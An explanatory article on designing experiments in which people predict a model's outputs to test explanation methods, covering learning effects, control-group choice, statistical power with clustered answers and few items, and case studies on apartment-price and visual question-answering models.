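# Sample size, learning effects and choice of participants in experiments where people predict a model's behavior

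## What a simulation experiment measures and what can distort the result

In a simulation experiment, people predict the outputs of a machine-learning model, usually with explanations of the model in one condition and without them in another. Researchers run these experiments to test whether a method for explaining models helps people understand them. If people who read the explanations predict the model better than people who did not, the explanations presumably taught them something about its behavior. But people also get better at predicting a model by watching it, repeating the task and guessing cleverly, and in a carelessly designed experiment, these improvements look like a benefit of the explanations.

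An explanation in this sense is information about why the model produced a particular output, or how it produces outputs in general. For an image or a curve, it is often a heatmap, a colored overlay marking the regions that most influenced the output. For text, it may be a list of weighted words. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) showed participants film reviews in which a few words each had a number, positive if the word pushed the model toward classing the review as favorable and negative if it pushed the other way. Language models can also write out reasons in sentences. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) note that a highlighted sentence, a map of important words and a fluent written rationale may support very different kinds of understanding, and they propose prediction as a common measure. Explanations need some such measure because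 they can be wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that many methods approximate a complex model with something simpler and rarely capture its reasoning in full.

### Why prediction serves as a test of understanding

The idea goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argued that people need explanations when nobody can fully specify what a system should do. For example, engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a bank may find fairness too abstract to encode in its loan model. Someone who understands the model can notice what the specification left out. But in their view, most claims that a model was interpretable rested on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

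Their remedy was to match each claim with a suitable kind of evaluation. Experts can try the explanations in their real work, which gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive option. Researchers can also compute a formal score without involving people. Prediction tasks fall between these two, with ordinary people doing a simplified task that keeps the essential parts of the real one. The right answer is the model's actual output, which the researchers have on record, and the task works even for a bad model.

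Predicting a model is only one part of understanding it, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. They concede that a participant might learn to associate a highlighted shape with an output without understanding the rule behind it. They defend the test as a minimal requirement because explanations that cannot help people predict a model in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This argument is persuasive when a user has to anticipate the model's behavior. It is less so when a bank clerk only needs to notice that one rejection was based on a mistyped income, which the clerk could do without being able to predict the next case.

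### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Suppose a bank tests a loan model on past borrowers, so it already knows who repaid. The model subtracts twice a borrower's existing debt from their yearly income and outputs "approve" if at least 20,000 remains. Participants do not know this rule.

| Borrower | Yearly income | Existing debt | Income minus twice the debt | Model's output | What happened |
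|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | approve | repaid |
| Ben | 50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | reject | repaid |
| Carla | 30,000 | 2,000 | 26,000 | approve | defaulted |

An explanation of Ben's rejection could be a weighted list (income +50,000, debt −40,000, total 10,000, minimum 20,000), a table row with the debt cell shaded dark red, or the sentence "existing debt is too high for this income".

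In forward simulation, participants see an input and predict the model's output, which the researchers hide. For example, they might study Ana's and Ben's cases, with outputs and explanations, and then see Carla's income and debt. Participants who think only income counts will answer "reject", because Carla earns the least. Those who have learned from the weighted lists that debt counts double and that the minimum is 20,000 can work out the correct answer, "approve". Carla's later default doesn't affect which answer is correct, because Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for the model's output "regardless of the true output".

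In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input and its output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input. For example, they learn that the model rejected Ben and predict what it would output if his debt were 10,000. The correct answer is "approve", because 30,000 would remain. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed a different task, in which participants say what must change to obtain a desired output, for instance that Ben's debt must fall to 15,000. Hase and Bansal substituted the prediction task because it is easier to run at scale than one that calls for creative answers. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) still used the older form in *Rules or Weights?*, where participants moved a slider for one attribute as little as possible to flip the model's output. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, because a coin toss gets half of the yes-or-no predictions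 right but can't be used to choose an attribute and a new value for it.

The size of the change also varies. Hong and Roth keep a text passage fixed and replace the question about it, which is a much bigger change than editing one number in Ben's file. They also use a second language model instead of a person to make the predictions.

Simulation accuracy is the share of predictions that match the model's actual output, whether or not that output is correct. In the example of the three borrowers, a participant who knew exactly who would repay, and answered accordingly, would say "approve" for Ana and Ben and "reject" for Carla. All three answers would be right about the borrowers, but only one would match the model's output, so the participant's simulation accuracy would be one in three. The gain from an explanation is simulation accuracy with the explanation minus simulation accuracy without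 it.

Researchers must also decide which items to score. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), annotators first judge whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, implies any output for the changed question, and the score covers only the items where it does. This measures how reliable an explanation is on the items it applies to. An explanation that applies to very few items can still score extremely well, so Hase and Bansal require a prediction for every item.

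### One participant's session

Dana takes part in an experiment on the loan model. She could be a crowdworker (someone recruited and paid through an online platform such as Prolific), a student, an unpaid volunteer, or a domain expert (here, a loan officer). If she is paid, she could receive a flat fee, an hourly wage, or a bonus that rises with the number of the model's outputs she predicts correctly.

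Dana begins with instructions and a short check that she has understood them. She is most likely to miss that she should predict the model's answer, not judge the borrower herself. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told participants to predict a "robot's" answer and set aside their own beliefs. If Dana guesses the true answer anyway, her score depends on how often the model is right. If the model is right on 90% of the test items, a person who knows the true answers can score 90% by giving them, without understanding the model.

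Hase and Bansal removed this advantage by selecting items so that the model's outputs were correct and incorrect equally often. Participants who always predict the correct answer then match the model's output 50% of the time. Other researchers prevented participants from using prior knowledge. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous, but renamed its outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2". Baer and colleagues used artificial curves that nobody could know anything about beforehand. However, balancing the items makes the model seem to err half the time, and removing the meaning from a task makes it unlike the work of someone who knows the subject.

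Dana then sees the learning examples, say sixteen past borrowers with the model's output for each, along with explanations if she is in the treatment condition. With or without explanations, she may notice that the model tends to reject people with large debts, and her predictions may improve. Improvement that comes from seeing the model's outputs is a learning effect. It can continue after the examples end. Bin Rawshan and colleagues revealed the model's output after every forward prediction, so a participant's score combines early predictions with later, better-informed ones. Baer and colleagues separated learning from scoring by giving participants 20 training trials with feedback, then 20 scored trials without it.

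When Dana reaches the test items, the explanation can distort the result. If Carla's file comes with the weighted list "total 26,000, minimum 20,000", Dana only has to compare two numbers. Hase and Bansal object that the original definition of forward simulation, which gives participants an input along with its explanation, makes the task trivial in this way for many explanation methods. They therefore explain only the learning examples and test people on different inputs, so participants must remember what they learned.

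There are less drastic solutions. Baer and colleagues keep their heatmaps on screen during the test, but the heatmaps mark only where the decisive feature lies on the curve, so participants still have to see for themselves whether it is a peak or a valley. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also left the explanation visible on some trials and hid only the prediction that follows from it. They chose items on which that prediction matched the model 90% of the time, so a participant who applied the displayed rule without error would score 90%. A high score in such a test shows that people can apply an explanation they are looking at, but not that they could predict the model's behavior without it.

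In a counterfactual test, the explanation reveals less of the answer because it explains the model's output for the original input. But participants can still take a shortcut by repeating the original output. Someone who answers "reject" for every changed version of Ben's file will do well if most of the changes are too small to change the output. Hase and Bansal gave each changed input an even chance of keeping the original output, and Hong and Roth counted how often their language-model judges repeated the original answer.

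Meanwhile Dana is getting used to the task. She finds the numbers on the screen faster, and if the same borrowers appear again, she has already thought about them. This improvement from repeating the task or the same test items is called a practice effect. Fatigue has the opposite effect. *Reproducible Subjective Evaluation* (2022), which presents a tool for running human evaluations, randomizes the order of the items so that neither effect is concentrated on particular ones. Shuffling does not help, however, if every participant completes all the trials without explanations before any of the trials with them.

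### Choosing the comparison

At the end, Dana and everyone else in her condition each have a score. Researchers estimate the effect of the explanations by subtracting a comparison score from the condition's average, so the estimate depends on which comparison score they use.

In a before-and-after design, the same people take the test without explanations and then again with them. Each person is compared with herself, so differences in ability cancel out. This makes small groups more useful, which helps when the participants are professionals with little time. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that in around 30% of the papers every participant went through all conditions, and that these studies recruited fewer people.

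The weakness is that the second round differs from the first in more than the explanations. By then, Dana has practiced and may have read the examples twice. People who were unlucky in the first round also tend to do better in the second even if nothing has changed, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Researchers can't solve this by reversing the order, because participants would remember the explanations during the round without them. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave the same participants trials with and without explanations, the trials without them measured what people remembered of the explanations, not how they would have done if they had never seen any.

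A between-participants design avoids this by randomly assigning different people to different conditions. If both groups go through the same steps, practice and learning from the outputs raise both groups' scores and cancel out when the scores are compared. But chance differences between the groups add noise to the comparison, so the experiment needs more people to reach the same statistical power (the probability of detecting an effect that exists).

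Even with random assignment, researchers must decide what the control group sees. If the control group goes straight to the test without seeing any examples, the comparison measures the combined effect of examples, outputs and explanations. A no-explanation control group gets the same examples, outputs and test items as the treatment group, but no explanations. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), which replaces human participants with an algorithm, likewise generates its baseline data exactly like its treatment data, but without the explanation. In experiments with people, the treatment group may still spend longer on each example because it has explanations to read. Hase and Bansal held the number of examples constant and acknowledged that one could equalize the time instead.

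Researchers can also give every group explanations and vary their quality. Baer and colleagues did this with heatmaps at four levels of accuracy. Their comparison isolates the effect of accuracy, but it cannot establish whether a heatmap is better than none, because every group received one.

Some invented scores for the loan experiment show how much this choice matters. Dana's group studies sixteen borrowers with the model's outputs, takes the test, studies the same borrowers again with explanations added, and scores 72% when it repeats the test. A second group goes through the same two rounds without explanations. A third group takes the test once, without seeing any examples.

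| Comparison for the final 72% | Score without explanations | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Third group, no examples | 54% | 18 points |
| Dana's own group, first round | 65% | 7 points |
| Second group, same examples and rounds | 72% | 0 points |

All three subtractions are correct, and the 18-point improvement is real. People who went through the training predict the model better than people who did not, but the explanations contributed none of that improvement. A bank that wanted its staff to anticipate the model could get the same result by having them read the sixteen files with the model's outputs twice.

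## How many participants and test items a simulation experiment needs

Suppose the bank tests its explanations against a no-explanation control group. The group with explanations scores 65% and the control group 60%. The explanations may have added five points, or the group that received them may by chance have included more people who are good at the task. How well the bank can tell these two possibilities apart depends on how many people took part, how many borrowers each of them judged, and how large an effect the bank is looking for.

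### Power and the smallest detectable gain

Researchers usually start by assuming that the explanations have no effect, then calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, they call the result statistically significant. A two-sided test counts differences in both directions, because explanations can also confuse people. The 5% is the rate of false alarms when explanations have no effect, not the probability that a given significant result is wrong.

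Statistical power is the chance of a significant result when the explanations help. By convention, studies aim for at least 80% power, which means they miss an effect of the planned size up to one time in five. Power depends on the size of the effect, so an experiment that is almost certain to detect a gain of ten points may be more likely than not to miss a gain of three. The smallest detectable gain is the smallest true improvement that a study has an 80% chance of detecting.

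If all answers are independent of one another, a standard approximation gives the number of answers that each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the true simulation accuracy without explanations and p₂ the true accuracy with them. A difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Adding 0.84 raises the chance of a significant result from 50% to 80%. The terms in square brackets measure how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance.

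For a rise from 60% to 65%, the term in brackets is 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.4675. Dividing by 0.05² gives 187, and multiplying by 2.80², or about 7.85, gives roughly 1,470 answers per group. Small gains take many more answers to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 350 answers per group, while detecting a rise from 60% to 62% takes about 9,300.

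### Why one person's answers count for less

The bank could collect 1,470 answers by asking 46 people about 32 borrowers each. But those answers aren't independent. Someone who has worked out that debt counts double will do well on most of the 32 borrowers, and someone who thinks only income matters will do badly on many of them. Statisticians call this clustering, and they correct for it by multiplying the required number of answers by

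1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With m = 32 and r = 0.05, the factor is 1 + 31 × 0.05 = 2.55. The bank then needs about 3,740 answers per group, or 117 people.

With an average accuracy of 60%, even a correlation of 0.05 means that people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so roughly two-thirds of participants would fall between 49% and 71%. The required sample depends heavily on the correlation, which researchers rarely know in advance. The bank needs 75 people per group if r is 0.02 and 189 if it is 0.10.

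Ignoring clustering in the analysis is worse than ignoring it when planning the experiment. If the bank tests 3,740 clustered answers as though each came from a different person, it underestimates how much results vary by chance, and useless explanations produce a "significant" result 22% of the time instead of 5%.

Up to a point, giving each person more items is an easy way to gain power. The table shows how many people each group needs to detect the rise from 60% to 65% with r = 0.05.

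| Items per person | People per group | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,468 | 1,468 |
| 8 | 248 | 1,984 |
| 16 | 161 | 2,576 |
| 32 | 117 | 3,744 |
| 64 | 96 | 6,144 |
| 128 | 85 | 10,880 |

Going from 8 items to 32 cuts the number of people needed by more than half. Going from 32 to 128 reduces it by another 32 people per group, but nearly triples the number of answers, and tired participants may start answering carelessly. No number of items brings the requirement below 74 people. A very long test measures each person's accuracy almost perfectly, but the bank still needs to test more people to find out how much they differ from one another.

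The factor doesn't apply in this form to a before-and-after design, where the only variation between people that matters is in how much they gain from the second round. These gains can vary much less than people's general ability.

### Why a few items limit the conclusion

Adding participants makes the result more precise only for the borrowers in the test. With enough participants, the bank could be almost certain that explanations help people predict the model's output for these 32 files and still not know whether explanations help with other borrowers' files.

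Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, criticized language researchers for testing whether their results would hold for other people but not whether they would hold for other words, and then writing as if they had shown both. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, showed that when both the people and the items are samples from larger populations, a small set of items limits the power an experiment can reach, however many participants it has.

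In the loan experiment, explanations might help a lot with borrowers who have high incomes and large debts, where intuition misleads people, and not at all with borrowers whom everyone would reject. Suppose the gain across all possible borrowers averages five points, with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 32 borrowers in the test, the average gain has a standard error of 15 ÷ √32, or about 2.7 points, even if infinitely many people take part. The smallest detectable gain is then about 7.4 points, compared with about 15 points for a test with only eight borrowers. Detecting the five-point average would take at least 71 different borrowers.

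Nobody has to judge all 71 items, because the bank can draw a different set of 32 for each participant from a large pool. This adds some noise, since some people get harder sets. The bank would then analyze the answers with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of the explanations while allowing for differences between participants and between items. To support a claim about new borrowers, the regression must also allow the benefit of the explanations to vary from item to item. A fixed set of items is still reasonable if the bank cares only about those cases, or if they cover nearly every kind of case the bank's model will handle.

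### Why significant results from small studies are too large

A small study can miss a real benefit, and even when it detects one, the result is misleading. Suppose the true gain is five points, from 60% to 65%, and many teams run the loan experiment with 32 items per person and r = 0.05. The next table gives approximate results for different group sizes, treating the items as fixed so that only the number of people changes.

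| People per group | Smallest detectable gain | Chance of detecting the 5-point gain | Average gain among significant results in favor of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.8 points | 21% | 10.9 points |
| 50 | 7.6 points | 45% | 7.4 points |
| 117 | 5.0 points | 80% | 5.6 points |
| 200 | 3.8 points | 96% | 5.1 points |

With 20 people per group, the observed difference must be at least 8.5 points to be significant. A team that observed the true gain of five points would report no significant difference. Only teams that overestimate the gain by chance get a significant result, and on average they report more than twice the true gain. If journals accept only significant results, a reader who averages the published studies will also overestimate the gain.

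Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, called this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error. A significant result in the wrong direction is a Type S (sign) error. Sign errors are rare in the example but become more common as the true effect shrinks relative to the noise. Finding a significant effect therefore doesn't show that a study was big enough. Calculating power afterwards from the observed effect doesn't show it either, because luck has inflated that effect. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, advise against this calculation, partly for this reason.

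### Testing many methods at once

Researchers often compare several explanation methods in one experiment. If five methods are all useless and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them produces a significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Testing each method on both forward and counterfactual simulation makes ten comparisons and raises the chance to 40%. The tests usually share a control group, which makes their results similar and lowers these figures somewhat. But the chance of a false positive rises with every extra analysis, such as scoring subgroups of participants, dropping difficult items or trying another measure of accuracy.

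The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each result must reach the 0.5% level. In the loan experiment, this raises the requirement from 117 people per group to 199. The bank could avoid much of this increase by naming one main comparison before collecting data and treating the others as exploratory. Preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and analyses in advance, lets readers check which comparison was the main one, but it doesn't fix a study that is too small.

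Choosing the best-scoring of several methods also exaggerates its effect. If five methods each add exactly five points, the one that scores highest in a small experiment will probably appear to add more than five, and the researchers will be tempted to explain a difference that is due to chance.

### Planning with artificial data

The formulas assume groups of equal size, the same number of answers from everyone and a simple comparison of averages. Real experiments often don't meet these assumptions, so Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by generating artificial data on a computer. This is also called simulation, but it is unrelated to people predicting a model's behavior.

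In their introductory example, 65% of all people prefer one dialogue system to another. A computer simulates 25 people, each with a 65% chance of preferring the better system, and tests whether the result differs significantly from an even split. It repeats this thousands of times. Power is the share of repetitions that give a significant result in the right direction, and it is about 30% with 25 people and over 80% with 100. Significant results exaggerate the preference here too. With 25 people, a result in favor of the better system is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) prefer it.

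For the loan experiment, the bank would assign each simulated participant an ability and each borrower a difficulty, then add an assumed benefit from the explanations that varies between participants and between borrowers. It would repeatedly generate right and wrong answers from these values and run the same analysis it plans for the real ones, including the rules for excluding careless participants. If too few of the simulated experiments give a significant result, the bank can check whether more participants or more borrowers would help before it pays anyone.

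A power analysis is only as reliable as its assumptions. Card and colleagues suggest basing these on earlier data where possible and reporting power for a range of values. Pilot studies can help estimate how much participants vary in ability and test items in difficulty. They are less useful for estimating the size of the effect, because a pilot with 15 people has all the problems of a small study, and a team that continues only after an encouraging pilot will start from an exaggerated estimate. It is safer to choose the smallest gain that would make the explanations worth having and plan the experiment to detect it.

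### Sample sizes in practice

Card and colleagues also examined the size of studies in language processing. They collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers in the main session of a leading 2019 conference. In each comparison, people rated the output of a new system against its best competitor. People rated 100 items or fewer in 69% of the comparisons, and each item received three ratings in 57%. The papers did not report the number of ratings per item for 34% of the experiments, or the total number of raters for 28%.

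One power analysis fitted mixed-effects models to several large datasets of human ratings and used them to simulate experiments. With the variation typical of most of these datasets, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Even under favorable assumptions, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items took ten or more ratings per item. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports a median of 100 texts per human evaluation and also describes this as too few to detect small differences between models.

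Tests without human raters had the same problem. One widely used test set of 1,725 sentence pairs could reliably detect only improvements of at least 1.6 percentage points over the best model of the time, but the improvements papers claimed on it averaged 0.6 points.

These figures describe papers from before 2020, and rating a text for quality is a different task from predicting a model's behavior. A study in which three people rate 100 texts has too few people per item, whereas a simulation experiment typically gives everyone the same few dozen items and has too few of both people and items. But the same calculation applies to simulation experiments, and so does the complaint about reporting, since correcting for clustering requires knowing how many people gave how many answers.

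Some recent studies of how people use AI systems and explanations have recruited a few hundred participants online. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested a chatbot that corrects people's misreadings of explanations with 316 participants, after interviewing nine people. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) preregistered an experiment with 304 participants. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rank replies from language models. None of these was a simulation experiment, but they give an idea of how many participants researchers can afford to recruit.

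The loan experiment needs 117 participants per group, so a total of 300 is enough for only two groups. Under the same assumptions, the smallest gain that 300 participants allow an experiment to detect is about 4.4 points with two groups, 6.2 between any two of four groups, and 7.6 between any two of six. Wu and colleagues avoided dividing their participants by showing everyone all six combinations of detail and confidence in the AI's answers. That works for the wording of separate messages but less well for explanations, which people remember from one condition to the next.

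The power figure reported for a study can mislead in a similar way, because it may apply to only one of the study's comparisons. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to judge a language model's answers to difficult questions. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. The power analysis gave 85% power to detect a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but only for the key test of whether people who had talked to the model were more accurate than the model alone. That test compares all 192 people with a fixed score. A comparison between the two halves has only 96 people in each group, and if it uses their average scores, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.4 standard deviations. An experiment of this size could easily miss a modest benefit from reading both arguments.

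### Thousands of people predicting apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk for the four preregistered experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021). An earlier user study that the paper cites had tested only 47 students on two kinds of rule-based model.

Their model predicted the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighborhood. The simpler version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. A second version used six more features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers kept only apartments for which both versions gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000. They randomly assigned participants to one of five groups. Four groups saw either the two-feature or the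 eight-feature version, with either the full formula or only the names of the features. The fifth group had no model.

Participants who were given a model first saw ten apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the actual price themselves. Simulation error was the absolute difference in dollars between their guess and the model's prediction. The main analysis used the first ten of the twelve apartments. The control group saw the model as a closed box, with no explanation.

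| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | Simulation error | Two against eight features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Formula or closed box, with two or eight features; no model | Lowest with the two-feature formula, t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001 | Lower with two, F(1, 994) = 119.54, p < 0.001 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | Same as in experiment 1 | Lowest with the two-feature formula, t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001 | Lower with two, F(1, 594) = 75.45, p < 0.001 |
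| 3. Own estimate before seeing the model | 1,000, of whom 999 analyzed | Four conditions with a model; closed box labeled "human expert" | Not measured | Two-feature formula followed no more closely than eight-feature box, p = 0.384 |
| 4. Warnings about unusual apartments | 800 | Formula or closed box, with or without a warning | Not measured | Not compared; all models had two features |

The size of the differences can be calculated from the test statistics and group sizes. Among people who saw the formula, average error was higher with eight features than with two by about 1.1 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.2 in the second, where a standard deviation is the typical spread between participants in the same condition. Among people with the closed box, the gap was only about 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is small enough to be chance. Seeing the formula helped a lot when it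 had two features, but when it had eight, people who saw it did somewhat worse than people who didn't. The researchers suspect that the numbers overwhelmed them.

Most experiments with 15 people per group would detect a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. The researchers chose a sample of 1,250 to have 80% power to detect a different effect, a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model when estimating the real price. They based this calculation on how much those estimates varied in a small pilot. On this measure, people who saw the two-feature formula did not differ significantly from people with the eight-feature box (p = 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.626 in the second). Such a result would mean very little with 20 people per group, but here it is decent evidence that any difference was smaller than $50,000.

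It is less clear whether the low simulation error reflects understanding, because the formula stayed on the screen during the test. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, participants could add $350,000 and $925,000 and subtract $260,000 to get the model's prediction of $1,015,000 before rounding. This arithmetic is easy with two features but tedious with eight. A pilot for the third experiment gives better evidence of learning. Participants estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model's formula and prediction for that apartment. The estimates of the group shown the two-feature formula were still closer to the model's predictions than those of the other groups, apparently because people remembered how much a bathroom added to the predicted price.

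Being able to predict the model did not help people catch its mistakes. The model priced an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet at about $1.5 million, which was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's formula corrected this price less than people who did not. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who were warned that the apartment was unusual. A single experiment, however large, could not have shown that the harm depended on the procedure.

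The second experiment also failed to reproduce one finding from the first. In the first experiment, participants were more confident in the two-feature formula's predictions than in the eight-feature box's (p < 0.001), a difference the researchers had not registered a hypothesis about. In the second, the standardized difference fell from 0.23 to 0.07 and was no longer significant, although the experiment had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The lower prices may have changed people's confidence, but the first result may also have been a chance finding among many measures, which theory predicts would shrink when the experiment was repeated.

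The weakest part of the design is the small number of test items. All participants judged the same ten apartments, because different sets would have added noise, and the mixed-effects models allowed for differences between participants. The apartments covered a representative range of the model's errors, which is better than picking them by hand. However, the second experiment reused them with smaller prices, so it repeated the result only with new people. This hardly matters for a gap as large as the one between the two formulas, since adding up two terms is easier than adding up eight for any apartment. But ten items would be far too few to detect a five-point gain from a heatmap or a list of weighted words.

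## Learning to predict a visual question-answering model from feedback alone

The simpler apartment model was a rule that people could read and apply. Nobody can write out such a rule for a neural network that answers questions about photographs, so people have to rely on partial explanations or learn by watching the network answer. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested both methods for visual question answering (VQA) with 280 Mechanical Turk workers, who made 28,000 predictions. Feedback on the network's answers helped a great deal, while none of the explanations had a significant effect. The study is good evidence that feedback works, but only weak evidence that the explanations don't.

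### Two tasks, and one session per worker

Each worker did one of two tasks. In failure prediction, they saw a photograph and a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. In exact-answer prediction, which the researchers call knowledge prediction, they chose the model's answer from the 1,000 answers it could give. Only exact-answer prediction is strictly forward simulation, because a worker can correctly predict a failure without knowing what the wrong answer will be.

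The model, which dates from 2016, answered 62.2% of questions correctly on a standard test, compared with 83.3% for people. Many of its mistakes followed a pattern. When asked for the color of a small object, it often gave the dominant color of the whole photograph. It also could not decline to answer, so it named an activity for "What are the people doing?" even when the photograph showed no people.

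The researchers picked seven common questions, including "Is it raining?", "What time is it?" and "How many people are there?". Each worker got one question and 100 photographs, 50 for training and 50 for the test. For failure prediction, each photograph was one that somebody had originally asked that question about. For exact-answer prediction, the photographs were chosen at random, so a worker might have to predict what color the model would give for an umbrella that wasn't there. Earlier research had found that about 79% of such pairings make no sense. Random pairings wouldn't work for failure prediction because a question about a missing umbrella has no correct answer.

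Nobody could take part twice, because workers would have carried what they learned about the model into the next session. This kept the conditions separate, but every session needed a new person willing to do an unusually long task. Sessions lasted about 10 minutes for failure prediction and 24 for exact-answer prediction. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the study, reports using two workers per question in each condition, which makes 14 workers per condition.

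### What people learned from feedback

After each training prediction, workers in the feedback condition saw a running score and found out whether the model had been right, or what it had answered. Workers without feedback went through the same 100 photographs, so the difference between the groups reflects learning from the feedback rather than practice. Neither group received feedback during the test.

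| | Failure prediction | Exact-answer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time | 58.29% ("correct") | 13.4% ("no") |
| Model's most common answer to each question | does not apply | 31.43% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |
| Gain from feedback | 13.09 points | 29.84 points |

These gains are large enough to trust even with 14 workers per condition. If two answers from the same worker have a correlation of 0.05, as in the loan example, the 95% confidence intervals are about 4 to 22 points for failure prediction and 21 to 39 points for exact answers.

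Part of the improvement in exact answers came from learning the model's most common answer to each question. It usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the weather in the photograph, and "kitchen" to "What room is this?". A worker who always predicted the most common answer to their question would have scored 31.43% on average. Workers without feedback scored lower, and workers with feedback scored almost 20 points higher, so those with feedback must also have learned how the answer changed with the photograph. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say these workers realized, for instance, that the model was bad at counting and based its answers on the rough layout of the scene.

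Workers also had to learn the model's vocabulary. When asked for the time, the model tended to answer "daytime" rather than a clock time, and a worker who chose "afternoon" would have scored nothing for that photograph. One worker complained of losing points over the distinction between "night" and "night time". People learn these word choices quickly from feedback, but knowing which word the model uses is a rather shallow kind of understanding. The rise from 21% to 51% therefore probably overstates how much people learned about how the model uses a picture.

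Most of this learning seems to have happened early. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report in the preprint that workers with feedback averaged 49.3% during training, almost as high as in the test, even though the training average includes their first, uninformed guesses.

It is harder to tell what people learned in failure prediction. The simple rule in the table always predicts success, but a worker who sees 50 results for a single question also learns how often the model gets that question right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model was right on 85% of the photographs for four of the questions and on 23% for the other three. Its overall accuracy would be 58%, about the same as in the study. Workers who noticed only whether the model usually got their question right, and made the same prediction every time, would average 82%. People could therefore reach the observed 76% without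 being able to tell which photographs the model would get wrong. A fairer benchmark would always predict the more common outcome for each question.

People had something to learn about the model's overall success rate. In a separate test described in the preprint, 88 untrained workers predicted whether the model would succeed on 1,000 pairs of questions and photographs. They expected it to succeed 75% of the time, but it succeeded 62% of the time, and they were often wrongly confident about counting questions. Their accuracy was 59.88%, slightly below the 61.52% they would have scored by always predicting success.

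The preprint also describes an attempt to speed up learning by training 14 workers on groups of 4 to 16 photographs that all received the same answer. These workers guessed the answers more easily in training (68.7%) but scored 41.6% on single photographs in the test. The researchers suspect that looking for what a group had in common kept people from learning to read individual images. That may be right, but with 14 workers per condition, a gap of 9.5 points is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce.

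### Three kinds of explanation

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation:

- Confidence bars showed how much confidence the model assigned to its five most likely answers, without revealing the answers.
- Attention maps highlighted the parts of the photograph and the words of the question to which the model gave most weight.
- Grad-CAM maps, which a separate technique computes from the network's gradients, highlighted the regions of the photograph that most supported the model's top answer.

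They showed these explanations at different stages and compared each version with workers who had the same feedback but no explanations.

| Feedback in training | Explanation in training | Explanation in test | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Feedback only |
| Yes | Yes | No | Feedback only |
| No | No | Yes | No feedback, no explanation |

Showing explanations throughout tests whether they help someone who is also learning from the model's answers. Removing them before the test shows whether people learned something from them that they could use later. Showing them only in the test shows whether they help someone who has never seen the model's answers. None of the three arrangements produced a statistically significant difference on either task.

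One reason could be that some explanations contained little useful information. The researchers trained small neural networks on tens of thousands of examples to predict the model's failures. A network that received only the five confidence values was right 61.43% of the time, barely better than always predicting success. Workers who had only feedback scored 75.75%, so the bars showing those five values could add little. A network that received all 1,000 confidence values reached 81%, which suggests that the useful information was in the values the bars left out.

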